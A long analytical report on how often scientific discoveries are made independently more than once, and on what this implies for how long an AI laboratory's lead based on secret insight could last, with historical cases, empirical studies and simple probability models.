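# Simultaneous independent discovery and how long a lead based on insight can last

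## What a multiple discovery is, and what it is supposed to show about leads

Scientists and inventors who know nothing of one another's work often arrive at the same result, sometimes within months. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus, as Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace did the theory of evolution by natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone at nearly the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives all three examples, and sociologists have compiled catalogues of others.

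Some people conclude from this record that if an AI laboratory pulls ahead because of an idea it keeps secret, its lead should be short. They reason that if duplicate discovery is as common as the catalogues suggest, a competitor should soon find the same idea without help, since competitors start from the same science.

The length of a lead matters because a temporary lead might become permanent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority in technology and other resources great enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. A project with a five-year lead has much more time to reach such a position before its rivals catch up than a project with a lead of a few weeks.

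### Multiples, lags and leads

A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently, at the same time or years apart. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or group has made. Much of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) used "multiples" as shorthand for similar discoveries by scientists working independently, and included cases in which the second finder came years after the first.

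Some discoveries are singletons only because the first finder published, and other researchers who would soon have made the same discovery dropped the problem. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton thought that singletons in general were "forestalled multiples" of this sort. Part of Merton's evidence was that scientists worry about being beaten to a discovery, presumably because they think a rival is close. If Merton was right, a discovery that would have been a singleton if published becomes a multiple when its finder keeps it secret, because rivals carry on working. The public may not learn of the duplication for decades, as happened with public-key cryptography.

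The lag is the time between the first discovery and a given rival's discovery of the same thing, and it varies enormously. Carl Wilhelm Scheele found oxygen in Uppsala about a year before Joseph Priestley found it in Wiltshire in 1774, according to the dates in Kevin Kelly's *The Technium*. Most accounts credit the discovery of single-wall carbon nanotubes to groups under Donald Bethune at IBM and Sumio Iijima at NEC in the 1990s, but *Multiple Discovery* (2026) points to evidence that Russian researchers had reported it in the 1950s, which would make the lag around forty years. Both cases count as multiples, so a list of multiples without dates doesn't show how long a lead lasts.

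In this report, an insight is an idea that someone can write down and that any competent group can use once it learns it. An insight-based lead is one that exists only because one group knows ideas its rivals do not. If every rival received a full written description of everything the leader knows, an insight-based lead would end as soon as the rivals had read the description and acted on it. A lead in compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model) would survive, because the rivals would still lack the chips. A lead based on factories would also survive.

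Practical skill is harder to classify. In 1845 James Joule, the son of a Manchester brewer, reported an experiment in which falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a container of water and the water grew warmer. The idea was simple but the measurement was difficult, and Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, trace Joule's success with it to the thermometers and know-how he had from the brewing trade. A rival who read his paper would have understood the idea that afternoon but might have needed months of practice to repeat the result. Organisation is also hard to copy, since several hundred researchers cannot learn to work to one plan by reading a memorandum. Most leads combine insight with other advantages such as these, and independent discovery can reduce only the part that comes from insight.

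### Degrees of independence

A discovery is independent if its finder made it without learning the result, directly or indirectly, from whoever had it first. Independent discoverers can still have a great deal in common, and how much they have in common affects what we can conclude from a duplicate discovery.

At one extreme, the two discoverers have had no contact, even indirectly through shared literature, teachers or correspondents. There are hardly any such cases in modern science. Merton dismissed the solitary scientist as a fiction, like the Robinson Crusoe of old-fashioned economics, because researchers who are far apart still respond to the same intellectual and social pressures.

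Far more often, the finders have read the same literature. They have shared foundations, meaning the published knowledge, tools and recognised problems from which all the rival groups start. In *English Men of Science* (1874), Francis Galton described "vague and imperfect ideas, which float in conversation and literature" until somebody quicker than the rest sees them clearly. Two people who start from the same foundations are still independent of each other, as long as neither has heard the other's answer.

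A rival may also know that someone has succeeded but not how. This removes doubt about whether a solution exists and makes it much easier to justify the money and staff for the search. The rival still has to find the method, so the discovery counts as independent, but it will probably come sooner than it would have from the literature alone.

Leakage is the passing of an insight to rivals through publications, departing staff, products or spying. Once a rival has learned how a discovery was made, it can no longer make that discovery independently.

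People who argue that AI leads are short can use only some of these cases. The most relevant are those in which the finders shared a literature and nothing more, because AI rivals are supposed to start from a common literature. Cases in which the later finder knew of the earlier success apply to a laboratory that reveals its result, say by selling a product, but hides the method. They make rivals look faster than they would be if the laboratory hid even the existence of its advance. Duplicate discoveries by complete strangers would be the most impressive evidence if there were enough of them to count. Cases of leakage don't belong in the evidence because, although leakage may well shorten leads, a laboratory can fight it with better security, which can't stop competitors from making the discovery on their own.

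Leakage can go unnoticed even by the person who benefited from it. Merton used the word "cryptomnesia" for forgotten reading or conversation that comes back as a seemingly new idea. In one of his examples, the statistician W. Allen Wallis and his co-author Harry Roberts numbered the tables in their 1956 textbook by the page on which each appeared, and an economist wrote to tell Wallis that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office and that, although he could not remember ever looking into it, he might have seen the system there, forgotten it and then thought it up again. A historian counting multiples has little chance of detecting leakage that the discoverer cannot, so some entries in the catalogues are presumably leakage that nobody noticed.

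### When two discoveries are the same

A multiple also requires that both parties found the same thing, which can be hard to judge. The best-known hard case is the conservation of energy, the law that energy can change form while its total amount stays constant. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who published a large early catalogue of multiples in 1922, counted it as one law that Joule, William Thomson, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz formulated independently in 1847, after Robert Mayer had done so in 1842.

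Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, examined this case in a 1959 essay, *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*. He found twelve people who had grasped essential parts of the idea. *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir 2019) recounts that Kuhn called them "pioneers" and avoided the word "discoverers" because their ideas diverged so much. Only Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz both stated the principle in general form and applied it with numbers. Sadi Carnot and three others had worked out a quantitative exchange between heat and work but no general law. Michael Faraday, Justus Liebig and two others lacked a quantitative concept of energy.

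Even the leading four are less alike than the list suggests. Colding, a Danish engineer, started from the religious idea that the forces of nature express God's essence and so cannot perish (Kragh 2009, *Conservation and controversy*). When he took this idea to his teacher, the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, in 1840, he got a cool reception and was told to do experiments. By 1843 Colding could report that the heat from friction is proportional to the work expended, but he did not calculate the ratio until 1847, when he got about 3.7 joules per calorie. Joule came to the subject because he wanted to know how much zinc electric motors consumed for the work they did. His 1845 figure was about 4.8 in the same units; the modern value is 4.2. Mayer had done no experiments of his own, as Colding often complained. Kragh concludes that only hindsight lets anyone say that Mayer and Joule discovered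 the same thing. The historian Kenneth Caneva has gone further and denied that Colding had any concept of energy or its conservation.

Yehuda Elkana objected to Kuhn's whole description on these grounds. He argued that two groups had worked on different problems and got different results. An English group studied how efficiently one mechanical power converts into another, while a mostly German group studied animal heat and philosophical questions about what nature conserves. The economist Jacob Schmookler made the complaint more generally in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), arguing that the duplicates in such lists often share a type and a name but differ in substance. For instance, Ogburn and Thomas credited the thermometer to at least six inventors, who need not have built the same instrument.

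For energy conservation, the lag depends on what counts as the discovery. If it is that heat and work exchange in proportion, Colding followed Mayer by a year. If it is a mathematical law for the whole of physics, Helmholtz has the best claim to it, in 1847, and Mayer's result of five years earlier was something less. Katzir writes about still earlier work, from the late 1810s on, in which physicists such as Augustin Fresnel and André-Marie Ampère got new results by assuming that nature conserves some quantity, or that nobody can create power out of nothing. The lag can therefore be one year, five years or nearly thirty. The discovery of oxygen is also hard to define. Priestley took the gas for ordinary air with something removed, and Kuhn, in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of his 1962 book, held that a new fact is not quite a scientific fact until scientists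 have adjusted their theory to it.

A reasonable reply to Schmookler, where leads are concerned, is that a competitor needs only the part of a discovery that confers the advantage, not the identical discovery. It may describe that part differently or reach it through muddled reasoning. The physicists and chemists Katzir discusses are good evidence for this. Fresnel, Ampère, Faraday and Liebig disagreed about what nature conserves and often defined it vaguely, but they still used the idea of conservation to derive new results about light, electromagnetism, batteries and animal heat before anyone had formulated the principle.

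*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) applies a similar test to more than 40 million journal articles. Two papers count as the same discovery if each independently displaces the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the earlier one. The test is loose because two papers can displace a third for different reasons. But it measures whether one result can substitute for another, which is closer to what a competitor cares about than whether the two discoverers would have agreed on a definition.

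A later discovery ends the first finder's lead only if it lets the later finder do what the first could do, so partial overlap is not always enough. For example, someone who knew in 1843 that heat was proportional to work, but did not know the ratio, could not have calculated the most work a ton of coal could yield. Compilers of multiple discoveries have seldom recorded whether the later finder could do the same things as the first.

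### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the case for short leads runs as follows. Each premise comes with the finding that would defeat it.

1. Important discoveries are often multiples. Evidence that the catalogues collect exceptions, or that most of their entries lump different discoveries together, would defeat this.
2. Shared foundations are the reason. The premise fails if the duplicates come mostly from leakage or from luck.
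3. The frequency of multiples shows how soon a rival would find a withheld insight. It shows no such thing if discoveries can be duplicated often and still slowly.
4. AI laboratories share foundations in the same way. They do not if each of them now builds mainly on private results that the others have never seen.
5. AI leads rest on such insights. This is false if the leaders owe their position to compute, practical skill or organisation.

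The conclusion is that no laboratory leads for long by insight alone.

The energy case bears on the second premise as well as the first. Kuhn named three shared causes: a growing number of known processes that convert one force into another, the concern with engines, and a German philosophical belief in a single indestructible force. Katzir reports that later historians rejected the first and third. Physicists had known of many conversion processes since the late eighteenth century, which is too early to explain a rush of discoveries in the 1840s, and closer study found no link between the German philosophy and any of the important contributors. The concern with engines did influence some of the pioneers, including Joule, but not Helmholtz. So even in the most closely studied multiple, historians who agree that the pioneers shared foundations still disagree about which of those foundations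 led to the discovery.

Leakage may partly explain the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for the July 2026 joint meeting of two history-of-science societies, raises the number of pioneers from twelve to twenty and reports that virtually all of them either had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. It also reports that Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought. The published abstract does not set out the evidence, and a pioneer could have known some of a colleague's work without getting the law from him. According to Kragh, Colding knew nothing of Mayer or Joule in 1843. *Kuhn Revisited* also gives a large role to shared ideas, chiefly the view of heat as the motion of molecules, so it replaces Kuhn's common causes with different ones. Still, if it is right about the contacts, fewer of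 the twenty were independent than the usual account implies.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which infers that discoveries will be duplicated soon from the fact that they are often duplicated. A laboratory with a secret wants to know the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that a rival independently finds the same insight, which is different from the proportion of discoveries that are duplicated. Merton saw part of this difficulty in 1963. He thought that multiples did show discoveries to be inevitable, but only under conditions that he called "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He therefore warned the agencies that pay for research that if they cut "wasteful duplication" and fund only one or two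 groups per problem, a discovery that had looked inevitable may not arrive within that time. The same would hold in any field where only a handful of groups can afford to look.

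## How often discoveries are made more than once, and why

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples in 1922. According to AcaWiki's short summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know beforehand what it will be. Merton's later catalogue had 264 cases by 1961, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's reached 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand, according to *Is Science Inevitable?*.

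The catalogues prove that duplicate discovery happens, but not how often. Ogburn and Thomas did not count the discoveries of the same period that had only one finder, so their 148 cases could be most of the important discoveries or a tiny fraction of them. The lists probably also favour duplicates that led to priority disputes, because those disputes left letters and pamphlets for historians to find. A scientist who learns that a rival got there first may simply put his notes away.

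Merton thought that nearly all discoveries are made more than once. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, quotes him writing in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons are the exceptions that need a special explanation. Some of his best evidence came from Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left many results unpublished, which others later discovered without access to his papers. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the inverse-square law of electric force in 1785, about twelve years after Cavendish had established it, and Georg Ohm published his law of electrical resistance in 1827, more than forty years after Cavendish had found it. Unpublished results are a fair test of Merton's claim because, unlike published ones, they could not have led rivals to give up on the problem.

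Merton's claim is hard to refute for published results. A discovery made by two people counts as a multiple, and if only one person made it, Merton could reply that publication stopped the others. A historian can seldom show that nobody else was close. Merton took scientists' worry about rivals as indirect evidence, but it turns out to be a poor guide. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, surveyed 822 authors in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. On average, respondents put the chance that a competitor would beat them between submission and publication at 27%. Based on the field's records, it was about 3%. Structural biologists apparently fear many rivals who do not exist, so we cannot infer from their fear that most singletons are forestalled multiples.

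### Studies with a denominator

Measuring how often discoveries are made more than once requires a whole population of discoveries and some way to tell which of them had a second finder. In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. 63% said that someone had anticipated their work at least once, and 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project. Clancy doubles the second figure to about 2.5% per project, assuming that the average respondent was halfway through. The two results are roughly consistent, because small risks add up over a career. At 2.5% per project, a scientist who takes on forty projects has about a 64% chance of being anticipated at least once. Both results depend on the respondents' own judgement of what counted as the same result.

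Structural biology allows a stricter count, partly because a protein structure has one right answer, which makes it much easier to tell whether two teams found the same thing. Journals also require scientists to deposit each new structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive usually keeps each entry confidential for two to six months. If a second team deposits the same structure before the first team's entry becomes public, both teams have finished the work and neither can have taken the answer from the other's entry. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. Clancy, who worked from a 2020 draft of the study, gives 2.9% of proteins. The figures probably differ largely because a race between two teams counts as two projects but only one protein.

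The count covers only very close finishes. A team that would have finished a year after the winner does not appear among the 1,611 races, because by then the winner's structure was public. Hill and Stein separately studied teams that had collected their data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to go from data to deposit than the teams that lost at the last stage, and they were more likely to use the winner's structure to work out their own. They are forestalled multiples of the kind Merton described, so the 5% figure understates how often a second team was on the way to the same structure. There would have to be a great many more such cases, though, for Merton to be right about singletons in general.

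Other studies look for traces of duplication in text and citations. In one that Clancy describes, Painter and colleagues searched articles on evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms that were new to the field and that later authors kept using. They found 3,488 such terms, of which 197, or 5.6%, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same authors, and Clancy guesses that correcting for this would lower the figure to 2% or 3%. The measure is also indirect, because most of the terms came from other fields, where the concept already existed. When two papers introduced such a term, their authors had each recognized that a borrowed idea would be useful.

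Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parentheses, reasoning that such papers probably report the same finding. His algorithm identified 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The papers in a pair tend to have similar wording and close publication dates, and journals often printed them back to back. The pairs are useful for studying duplicate discoveries but can't establish how common they are. Dividing the number of pairs by PubMed's 29.3 million papers gives a rate of less than 0.04%, but a pair could qualify only if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full text. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met those conditions. If only one in a hundred could, the rate would be nearly 4%.

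The lowest figure comes from American patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the matching years. Even if every interference was a true duplicate, the rate is 0.02%, around a hundredth of the rate for protein structures. The figure leaves out inventors who found the earlier patent in a search and never applied, and disputes that the parties avoided before the office opened a case.

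Clancy also tries a much looser measure. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners later cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting another application as not new. Many such rejections concern one over-broad claim that the applicant can narrow. After allowing for these, Clancy estimates that inventors duplicated at most 8% of patented inventions over a decade. Even this figure may include much copying. Lück and colleagues found that the number of later applications that collided with pending ones fell by only 5% to 15% after the patent office began publishing applications at 18 months rather than at grant. Earlier publication should have prevented more collisions if most of these inventors had been working independently and would have stopped on learning of the earlier application. The small drop is weaker evidence of copying if inventors don't search the patent files.

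Automated searches can now cover whole literatures, but their results need checking by hand. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a method that places papers close together if later scientists use them in similar contexts. It produced 18,417 candidate papers. The researchers examined 80 of these, all with more than 300 citations, and confirmed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, though, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications. That left 34 independent discoveries, so counting all 80 would have overstated the total more than twofold.

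*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports a similar search of papers from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers estimated that 0.20% of the 483,809 pairs of papers in their raw pool were simultaneous discoveries, and concluded that such discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics. They may be right, but one paper can belong to many pairs, so this figure isn't the percentage of discoveries that were made simultaneously. Taken at face value, 0.20% of the pool would still be almost a thousand pairs.

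Searches that depend on shared citations can also miss duplicates. *Same Problem, Different Field* (2026) points out that these searches pick up only papers on the same topic, so they will not connect the work of a statistician and a political scientist who solve the same mathematical problem under different names. This matters less for rival groups in one industry, who mostly read the same papers.

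### Promising problems attract more duplicates

All these studies count ordinary discoveries along with great ones, but Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers only major inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history, and looked for other inventors of each. He counted three kinds of duplicate: a description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, a serious attempt to build the invention, and a success or near-success. He found at least one kind of duplicate for 105 of the inventions, or 55%, and other successes or near-successes for 72, or 38%. Stainless steel, for example, had seven discoverers in four countries who did not know of one another.

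The 38% is more relevant to technological leads than the 55%. Potter's wider count includes the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who patented an idea for a transistor in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. A patent without a working transistor would not have threatened a competitor's lead. Even the 38% is generous, because it includes near-successes and because Potter generally accepted published claims that two efforts were independent. He did exclude obvious copying. For example, some accounts credit Thomas Hancock with vulcanised rubber alongside Charles Goodyear, but Hancock apparently began work on it only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and studying how it was made.

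Generous counting and longer time windows explain part of the gap between 38% and the roughly 3% for proteins, but importance probably explains much of the rest. The best evidence comes from within structural biology, where Hill and Stein built a statistical model to predict the citations a paper on a given protein would get. The model used only facts that scientists could have known before they started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. In the main data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, according to Clancy. Stein (2021), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, adds that teams finished the promising structures faster but did them less well. Both tendencies were weaker among scientists whose jobs made them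 care less about publishing first, which suggests that competition for credit draws teams to the same proteins.

Data on how discoveries fared afterwards agree but are harder to interpret. Papers on protein structures that several teams found received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for structures found by one team. Hagstrom's most-cited respondents were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even after he allowed for how much they had published. Examiners also cited valuable patents more often than others when they rejected later applications. In each case, the causation could run partly the other way, since being announced by two teams may itself draw attention to a discovery. The predicted citations avoid this problem because they use no information from after the discovery.

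For the first premise, it matters whether people can see in advance that a discovery will be important. Clancy argues that discoveries are least likely to have a second finder when their importance becomes clear only in hindsight, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried. His list includes both sorts of invention, such as the miner's safety lamp, which answered an obvious need, and electrical induction, whose value became clear only later, and the overall rate of multiple discovery is still high. But he did not compare the two groups, and he admits that his evidence is weak as a result.

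### Duplicates by chance

A high rate of multiple discoveries does not show that each discovery was bound to happen. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples, each taking hold of one at random. Many would grab the same apple as someone else, even though no apple was riper or easier to reach than the rest.

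The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, unconnected events coincide. If μ is the average number of independent finders per findable result, the share of results with exactly k finders is μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!, where e is about 2.718. When μ is 1, as in the orchard, about 37% of results (e^(−1)) are never found, another 37% have one finder, and the remaining 26% have two or more. Historians see only the 63% that somebody found. Multiples, the results with two or more finders, make up 42% of those (26.4 out of 63.2, before rounding), even though more than a third of all findable results were never found.

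An individual discoverer would find that someone else had made the same discovery more often than the 42% suggests. The other searchers have the usual 37% chance of all missing her result, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it too. The percentages differ because the 42% counts a result with five finders once, while the 63% counts it once for each finder. The same distinction explains why the share of proteins in structural biology is smaller than the 5% of projects. For a laboratory that wonders whether anyone else has its secret, the 63% is the right figure to use.

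For any other value of μ, the share of known results that are multiples is (1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ)). The 3% share for protein structures corresponds to an average of about 0.06 finders per result, and Potter's 38% for major inventions to about 0.9. That would give major inventions about fifteen times as many independent finders as the average protein structure, but the two shares are not quite comparable, because Potter's inventors could be years apart and Hill and Stein's teams only months.

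Simonton fitted Poisson curves to the catalogues in the late 1970s, and they matched well. He argued that chance could account for the pattern of multiples without appeal to the spirit of the age. This challenges Ogburn and Thomas, who took multiples as a sign of inevitability. It is less of a problem for the second premise, because the model assumes a common stock of findable results, like the one tree that Price's men all stand under, and a number of people able to find them. Shared foundations would supply both. Luck may then account for much of the difference between a result in that stock with two finders and one with none.

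In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner criticised Simonton's model for treating discoveries as unconnected events. Scientists communicate, and once someone has announced a result, others are less likely to keep looking for it. Simonton answered with computer simulations in which searchers could hear of one another's successes and failures. The simulated multiples had the same distribution as before, but the share of results that nobody ever found varied between versions. The 37% in the orchard example is therefore only an illustration, and we cannot infer from a catalogue of multiples how much remains undiscovered.

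A second difficulty is that more discoveries have many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts. Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two finders, 51 had three and 34 had four or more. A Poisson distribution fitted to the first two numbers predicts only about 13 with four or more. *Is Science Inevitable?* reports the same excess in Simonton's larger catalogue, in protein structures, and among 12,564 highly cited papers that displaced an earlier one. Compilers of catalogues might notice a discovery with six claimants more easily than one with two, but this can't explain the excess in the protein data, which no historian selected.

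Differences in how promising problems are would explain this. If a few problems draw dozens of teams and most draw hardly any, the popular ones will have many independent finders even if each attempt depends on luck. *Is Science Inevitable?* treats these long lists of finders as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable, which is reasonable for the popular problems. But the same data make that view less plausible for the rest. If duplicates are concentrated on a few problems, the typical problem has fewer finders than the average, so it is more likely than the average suggests that nobody else would have solved it.

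### Science across closed borders

If shared foundations cause duplicates, scientists who lose access to one another's work should duplicate each other less. Wars have occasionally made it possible to test this. After 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides mostly stopped until well after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that citations to work from the other side fell by 85% relative to their pre-war share.

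The three economists translated the titles of scientific papers into English, reduced the words to their stems and measured statistically how similar the topics were. For each paper they found the five closest titles from its own side and the five closest from the enemy's. Before the war, an American paper was about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. The similarity between the two sides then fell each year until the war ended. The decline stopped once the journals circulated again, but the two sides did not fully return to common topics. Relations stayed cold, and scientists from the two sides seldom met.

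This supports the second premise. Scientists on both sides in 1914 had much the same training and earlier work to draw on, and they kept their libraries. A few years without each other's new papers were still enough to lead them towards different subjects, so shared knowledge seems to need constant updating. The evidence is limited because titles show a paper's subject but not whether it repeats a discovery. Governments at war also steer scientists towards their own military needs, which could have separated the two sides even if they had kept receiving each other's papers.

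The Cold War divided scientists for much longer. Clancy draws on Borjas and Doran's study of how the collapse of the Soviet Union affected American mathematicians, which describes how far the two communities had grown apart. Andrei Kolmogorov developed important results on probability and random processes from the 1930s onwards and built a school in Moscow. His student Vladimir Arnold solved David Hilbert's thirteenth problem in the 1950s. The United States had no comparable school, and its mathematicians did much less in these areas than one would expect from their numbers. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* about a problem that had defeated him for twenty years. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that researchers in the Soviet Union had already done a lot of work on such problems.

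Some Soviet results had no American duplicate for decades, even though the United States had many competent mathematicians and the two countries had shared most of the mathematics written before the 1930s. A shared starting point was therefore not enough. Someone also had to be interested in the problem, and Kolmogorov's school ensured that people in Moscow were.

Other results did appear on both sides. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently laid the foundations of the theory of NP-completeness, which concerns problems whose solutions computers can check quickly but perhaps not find quickly. Kolmogorov shares credit with the Americans Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin for the idea of algorithmic complexity, a measure of how short a program can produce a given string of symbols. Borjas and Doran also found that the arrival of Soviet mathematics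 did not much change the total number of American papers or the citations they received. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet results may have reached the West anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently. He proposes looking for American equivalents of the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West. That would come closer than any existing study to measuring how often a capable rival duplicates an important result it has not seen.

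### Discoveries without a second finder

The strongest candidates for true singletons are discoveries that nobody made a second time, even in places where capable people had long been able to make them and had not heard of the first. The spherical earth may be the clearest example. The idea first appears in surviving texts in Plato's *Phaedo*, from the fourth century BC, and Aristotle examined the evidence in *On the Heavens*. Chinese astronomers kept careful records of the sky for many centuries, but most Chinese scholars continued to describe the earth as flat and square until Jesuit missionaries brought the Greek idea in the sixteenth century. As far as historians can tell, everyone elsewhere who came to believe that the earth is round learned it, directly or indirectly, from the Greeks. Merton's usual reply is that news of a discovery stops others from looking for it, but China was too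 isolated from Aristotle's work for that to explain this case.

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is a more recent candidate for a singleton. Einstein thought that special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, had been ripe for discovery in 1905, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics. He had no comparable competitors for general relativity, which he completed in 1915. Hilbert came close to the final equations in the same weeks, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer, so he was not an independent finder. Physics might still have reached the theory without Einstein. Merton held that other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of less gifted people to do so. If so, a discovery of this kind is a singleton only because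 too few people were working on it.

A long wait before a discovery is made or repeated does not show that it is a singleton. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone took notice. Nobody repeated the discovery until 1900, although it required little beyond a garden, patience and arithmetic. Three botanists then announced the same laws within months of one another. The maser, which amplifies microwaves and was the forerunner of the laser, also came after a long wait. According to a passage by Potter that the blog (Roughly) Daily reprints, its scientific and technological ingredients had been available for decades before the American physicist Charles Townes combined them. An observer in 1940 would have had good reason to think that nobody would invent the maser. But Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow arrived at it independently at about the same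 time as Townes.

Secrecy can also create a singleton that has little to do with ideas. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms in the seventeenth century, published what he saw but not how he made his lenses. Microscopes as powerful as his became generally available only many years later. His rivals knew what was possible but could not match him, and it is hard to say whether they lacked an idea or just his manual skill.

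To judge whether a singleton could easily have had a second finder, it helps to know when it first became possible. Potter asked an AI model, Claude, for the earliest date at which someone could plausibly have made each of 166 major inventions, and the earliest at which making it would have been straightforward. For more than half, the straightforward date was on average ten years or less before the actual one. But for 30, or 18%, the plausible date was more than a century before the invention, and for eight the gap was over a thousand years. All but one of the 30 date from before 1900. For the 60 inventions made after 1900, the straightforward date was never more than 50 years earlier.

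Some of the long gaps arose because the invention would have had little use earlier. Elisha Otis's safety brake for lifts had little purpose before powered lifts, and a hypodermic needle is not much good without a drug like morphine to inject. The parts existed, but the recognised problem, which is also part of the shared foundations, did not. Potter thinks a few inventions are different. The safety pin, Thomas Blanchard's lathe for copying irregular shapes and James Neilson's method of blowing hot air into iron furnaces would all have been useful earlier, but apparently nobody thought of them.

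Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess. Even with accurate dates, his list would be biased because it includes only inventions made by 1970. An invention that became possible in 1900 but had not been made by 1970 would have a gap of at least seventy years, yet it is not on the list. The short gaps after 1900 may therefore mean that inventors have become quicker to see what is possible, as Potter concludes, or they may partly reflect the omission of the slowest cases.

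## From the frequency of multiples to the length of a lead

According to the third premise, the frequency of multiples shows how soon a rival would find a withheld insight. Testing this requires converting a percentage into a number of years. The obvious starting point is the 2.5% chance per project, based on Hagstrom's survey, that another scientist makes the discovery first.

In the simplest model, the rival's chance of finding the insight on the next day doesn't depend on how long it has already searched, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying doesn't depend on its age. If λ is the rate per year at which the rival finds the insight, that daily chance is about λ/365. The probability that the rival still lacks the insight after t years is the product of its daily chances of failure, which is about e^(−λt). Integrating e^(−λt) from zero to infinity gives the average lag, 1/λ. A rival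 with λ = 0.05 would take twenty years on average.

The rediscovery rate, p, is the chance of a find within one year. It is related to λ by p = 1 − e^(−λ), so λ = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The two are almost equal when λ is small, but they differ at higher values because p, unlike λ, can't exceed 1.

| Chance that a rival finds the insight within a year | λ | Average wait | Time by which half of such insights are found | Share still unfound after 20 years |
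|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.025 | 40 years | 27 years | 60% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 9.5 years | 6.6 years | 12% |
| 39% | 0.5 | 2 years | 17 months | under 0.01% |
| 63% | 1 | 1 year | 8 months | practically none |

For the average lead to last only a year, rivals would have to find 63% of withheld insights within a year, about twenty-five times the rate in the first row. Potter's 38% for major inventions is much closer to 63% but not directly comparable, because his duplicates could be any number of years apart. If rivals had made 38% of the inventions within one year of the first inventor, the average lead would be about two years. If they had needed twenty years to reach 38%, it would be about 42 years. The frequency of duplicates therefore doesn't determine the length of a lead, and the third premise fails without the period over which the duplicates appeared.

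Even when λ is known, a single secret may last much less or much more time than the average. With an average lag of two years, a rival has a 22% chance of finding the insight within six months and an 8% chance of still lacking it after five years.

### Clancy's twenty-year extrapolation

Clancy does a calculation of this kind to estimate what would happen if the first finder of an idea had dropped it, which for everyone else is much like the finder keeping it secret. He assumes a constant 2% to 3% risk per year of being beaten to a result. The chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years is then 0.97 or 0.98 to the twentieth power, or 54% to 67%. If the 2% to 3% is the risk over a two-year project, the chance rises to 74% to 82%. His upper estimate for patents, that inventors duplicate 8% of them over a decade, is about 0.8% a year, or an average wait of about 120 years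 for a duplicate.

These waits last until someone in the field makes the same discovery. A particular rival would take longer, since it is only one of the searchers.

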